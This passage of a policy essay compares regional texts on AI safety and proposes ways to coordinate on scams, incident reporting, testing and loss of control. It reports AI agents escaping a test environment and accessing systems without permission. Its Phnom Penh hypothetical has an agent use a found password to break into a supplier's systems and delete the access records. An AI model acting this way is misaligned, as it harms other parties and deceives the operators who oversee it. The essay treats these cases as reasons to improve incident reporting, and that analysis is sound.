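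| Incident reporting | ASEAN's Expanded Guide | An office that receives reports and has to answer them |
| Shared testing | ASEAN's Expanded Guide, the African Union's strategy | Access to models before release |
| Limits on weapons-related misuse | ASEAN's page on frontier risks | Any action, and a ministry in charge |
| Limits on systems that could escape control | ASEAN's page on frontier risks, one passage in the Arab League's charter | An agreed sign that control is failing, and American consent |

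**Scams** are the easiest subject for coordination because governments can act on them without agreeing about AI. A bank can freeze a transfer whether or not the caller's voice was faked with AI. But the regional texts mostly recommend sharing good practice. Suppose a gang in a Cambodian compound clones the voice of a Manila woman's son, and she sends her savings to an account in Bangkok. The Philippine police need the Thai bank to freeze the money within hours, but neither ASEAN's guide nor APEC's statement obliges it to respond. Australia and ASEAN agreed in November 2026 to hold a ministerial meeting on transnational crime, including cybercrime and scam centres, which is a more promising place to negotiate such a duty than a meeting on AI.

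Deepfakes are harder to coordinate on because governments agree about only some of them. No government defends using deepfakes to steal money or to make sexual images of schoolgirls. Political deepfakes would revive the disagreement between the Latin American ministers, who worry about false content, and the Arab League, which also worries about content that offends a society's values. An agreement limited to fraud and sexual images could avoid that dispute.

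**Incident reporting** has slightly less support in the regional texts but more outside them. ASEAN wants a common understanding of what an incident is, the African Union wants public registers of incidents, and the Arab League, in its charter, tells developers to report security breaches at once. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, named incident reporting as one of a few practical matters on which countries could agree (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The United States and China have already promised each other incident reporting.

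Existing counts of AI incidents show why official reports would help. The World Internet Conference, using data from an OECD monitor, counts about 400 documented incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor gathers its cases from the news, so the rise reflects press coverage as well as harm. An AI system that wrongly cut off pensions in a Lao province would not appear there unless a journalist reported it.

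**Shared testing** has support in principle, but ideas of what to test for differ. ASEAN's guide is mostly about offensive, biased or inaccurate answers. Tan wants countries to measure the same things in the same way, especially whether a model can help with advanced cyberoperations or biological research, or take actions on its own. A tester in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur can run such tests on a model that is already on sale, but by then millions of people may be using it. Access before release depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

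Regional testers from countries that build no frontier models could write and run dangerous-capability tests in languages such as Khmer and Amharic, in exchange for early access to the models. Few people at the testing institutes in London or Washington speak these languages, and a model's safeguards may be weaker in them. This exchange would be fairer than most offers of "capacity building", because the developer's home country would also get information it needs.

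The regional texts contain hardly anything on weapons-related misuse that an agreement could build on. An agreement may still be easier to negotiate than this suggests, since most countries already belong to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons and no government argues that AI should help a novice make a toxin. The practical difficulty is secrecy, because a report that explained exactly how a model had helped would spread the method. Each state would therefore need an office that can receive such warnings and keep them confidential.

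Limits on systems that could escape control have little regional support and face the strongest opponent. But interest outside the regional texts grew quickly in 2026. Lee reports that Singapore joined more than 20 countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. By then, one OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, and another had accessed without permission an Australian government portal for health statistics.

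Tan's proposals might let countries reach an agreement without settling whether AI will ever escape for good. Countries would decide which test results should trigger extra safeguards. Developers and users would then limit which tools a model can reach, keep logs of what it does, and make sure an operator can step in. Governments would still have to agree on the trigger, and the experts' disagreement would return at that point.

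This order is almost the reverse of the priorities at the Bletchley summit. Negotiators who begin with scams can expect early results, but they may never get to the other issues. Incident reporting is the best way to connect the concerns at the two ends of the table, because the same form can record both a voice-cloning scam and an AI agent that ignored its instructions.

### A report from Phnom Penh

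Suppose a phone company in Phnom Penh uses an AI agent, built on an American frontier model, to keep its billing system running. The agent needs a file it doesn't have permission to open. It finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to enter a supplier's computers in Thailand. It then copies the file and deletes the record of its access, and the bills go out on time.

An engineer notices the next morning that the company's agent has broken into a supplier's systems. Under ASEAN's definition, this is an incident if it is serious enough, because the agent did not behave as its operators intended. But ASEAN's guide is voluntary and the company has good reasons to keep the break-in quiet, so the report may well go no further than the company.

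If the engineer does report it, the report will most likely go to the national team that handles computer emergencies. Its staff would want to know which machines the intruder entered, how, and what data it took. They would probably file the case as a stolen password. A safety researcher would care most that an AI agent chose to use the password and then covered its tracks, but the form may have no place for this because the staff work with a definition of security in which intruders are people.

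The next step would be to report to a regional body, but ASEAN's guide names no office to collect reports, and ASEAN's AI Safety Network had not yet opened as of July 2026. A Cambodian official could call a colleague at Singapore's institute, which belongs to the international testing network and could tell the British and American institutes. This would work only if the official knew whom to call and the colleague had time.

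The company could also write to the developer as a customer. This is the quickest route and the only one that doesn't require a government's involvement. The developer may have records of what the agent did and could check whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. But the developer decides whether to investigate, and nothing in ASEAN's texts requires it to answer Cambodia's government.

The laws that do bind frontier developers send incident reports to authorities outside the region. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, but its definition mostly involves death or injury, so a copied billing file would be unlikely to qualify. The European Union's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to the European Commission. The American government might use its new channel to warn China if it considered the case grave enough, but neither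 that channel nor these laws require anyone to warn Phnom Penh or Bangkok.

An African report would meet the same obstacles, except that Kenya belongs to the testing network, so its officials could raise a case directly with their foreign colleagues. The other 54 members of the African Union lack this channel. The public registers that the union recommends would at least put an incident on record, but developers might not read them.

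The chain therefore breaks in three places. The company need not report, the emergency team may not record that AI was responsible, and the developer need not reply. The second break is the easiest to fix, because national teams could add one question to their forms asking whether an AI system took the action without a person's instruction. Fixing the third would require each frontier developer to name a contact for foreign governments and promise to reply within a set time. Neither fix requires the governments to agree on what "safety" means.

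### One definition, several, or a pact among the builders

The most ambitious proposal is a single global framework. The World Internet Conference's report argues for one centred on the UN, with widely accepted standards as early as possible, because one country's rules cannot contain a risk that crosses borders. A shared minimum definition of safety would be the natural first step. It would also help translators, because *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure". Experts at Chinese institutions produced the report with others from Britain, Russia, Brazil, Sri Lanka and the Arab ICT Organization, so people from very different places can at least put their names to one text.

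Experts, however, do not have to sign for their governments. A definition that every government accepted would probably be like the New Delhi summit's "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, too vague to decide any real case. A more specific definition would get fewer signatures. The United States would almost certainly reject one that counted hate speech and damage to a society's values as harms, but without those harms the African Union and the Arab League would have to leave out much of what they mean by a safe technology.

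A second approach would let regions keep their own definitions but make them compatible. Tan comes close to this, saying that the point is "not to make every country regulate AI in the same way". Officials would agree on a few facts to record about any case, such as what the system did, how serious the harm was and who suffered it. ASEAN could then call the case an incident, and the African Union could call it a breach of safety and security. Okolo and Raji's research supports this approach. They report concerns that European rules fit badly in countries with different norms, economies and powers of enforcement, and they see regional strategies as a shift towards frameworks that suit local needs. Phar and Li likewise want ASEAN to build its own AI governance rather than rely on the superpowers.

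Officials can only match categories that exist on both sides. The African Union's strategy has no category for AI help with biological weapons, and neither it nor the Latin American ministers' declarations have one for loss of control. A table matching their terms with those of the testing institutes would cover fraud but have no matches for the gravest harms. The regional texts would therefore need additions before the categories could be made compatible, though a sentence on each missing risk would be enough to start with.

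The third proposal, a separate agreement among the states that build frontier models, has the advantage of speed. The United States and China announced their alert channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, while ASEAN's safety network had still not opened nine months after the bloc's leaders adopted it in October 2025. The US and Chinese governments also have authority over most of the companies that build these models, which no regional body has. An agreement between them is probably the only one with a chance of limiting what frontier models may do in the next few years.

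Other countries would have to trust the United States and China, which hardly trust each other. The two left Shenzhen with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If a quarrel over tariffs ended the talks, Cambodia and Kenya would lose whatever protection the talks had given them and would have no right to object.

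A reporter from Turkey's Anadolu Agency put a version of this objection to the Chinese government after the leaders of China, Russia and the United States had also met as a group of three in Shenzhen. The reporter asked whether such meetings would weaken the bodies in which other countries have a seat. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all countries are equal, whatever their size, and that China practises "true multilateralism", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026). He mentioned no way for the other countries to take part.

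The United States and China could meet part of the objection by promising to pass an alert on to any country whose people or computers it concerns. They would not have to give that country a vote or accept its definition of safety. They might still refuse, since an alert can embarrass a company or reveal a weakness that a spy agency wants to keep secret. But Washington could make this promise without accepting any international regulation, and it would give the phone company's engineer in Phnom Penh a warning that no existing arrangement guarantees.
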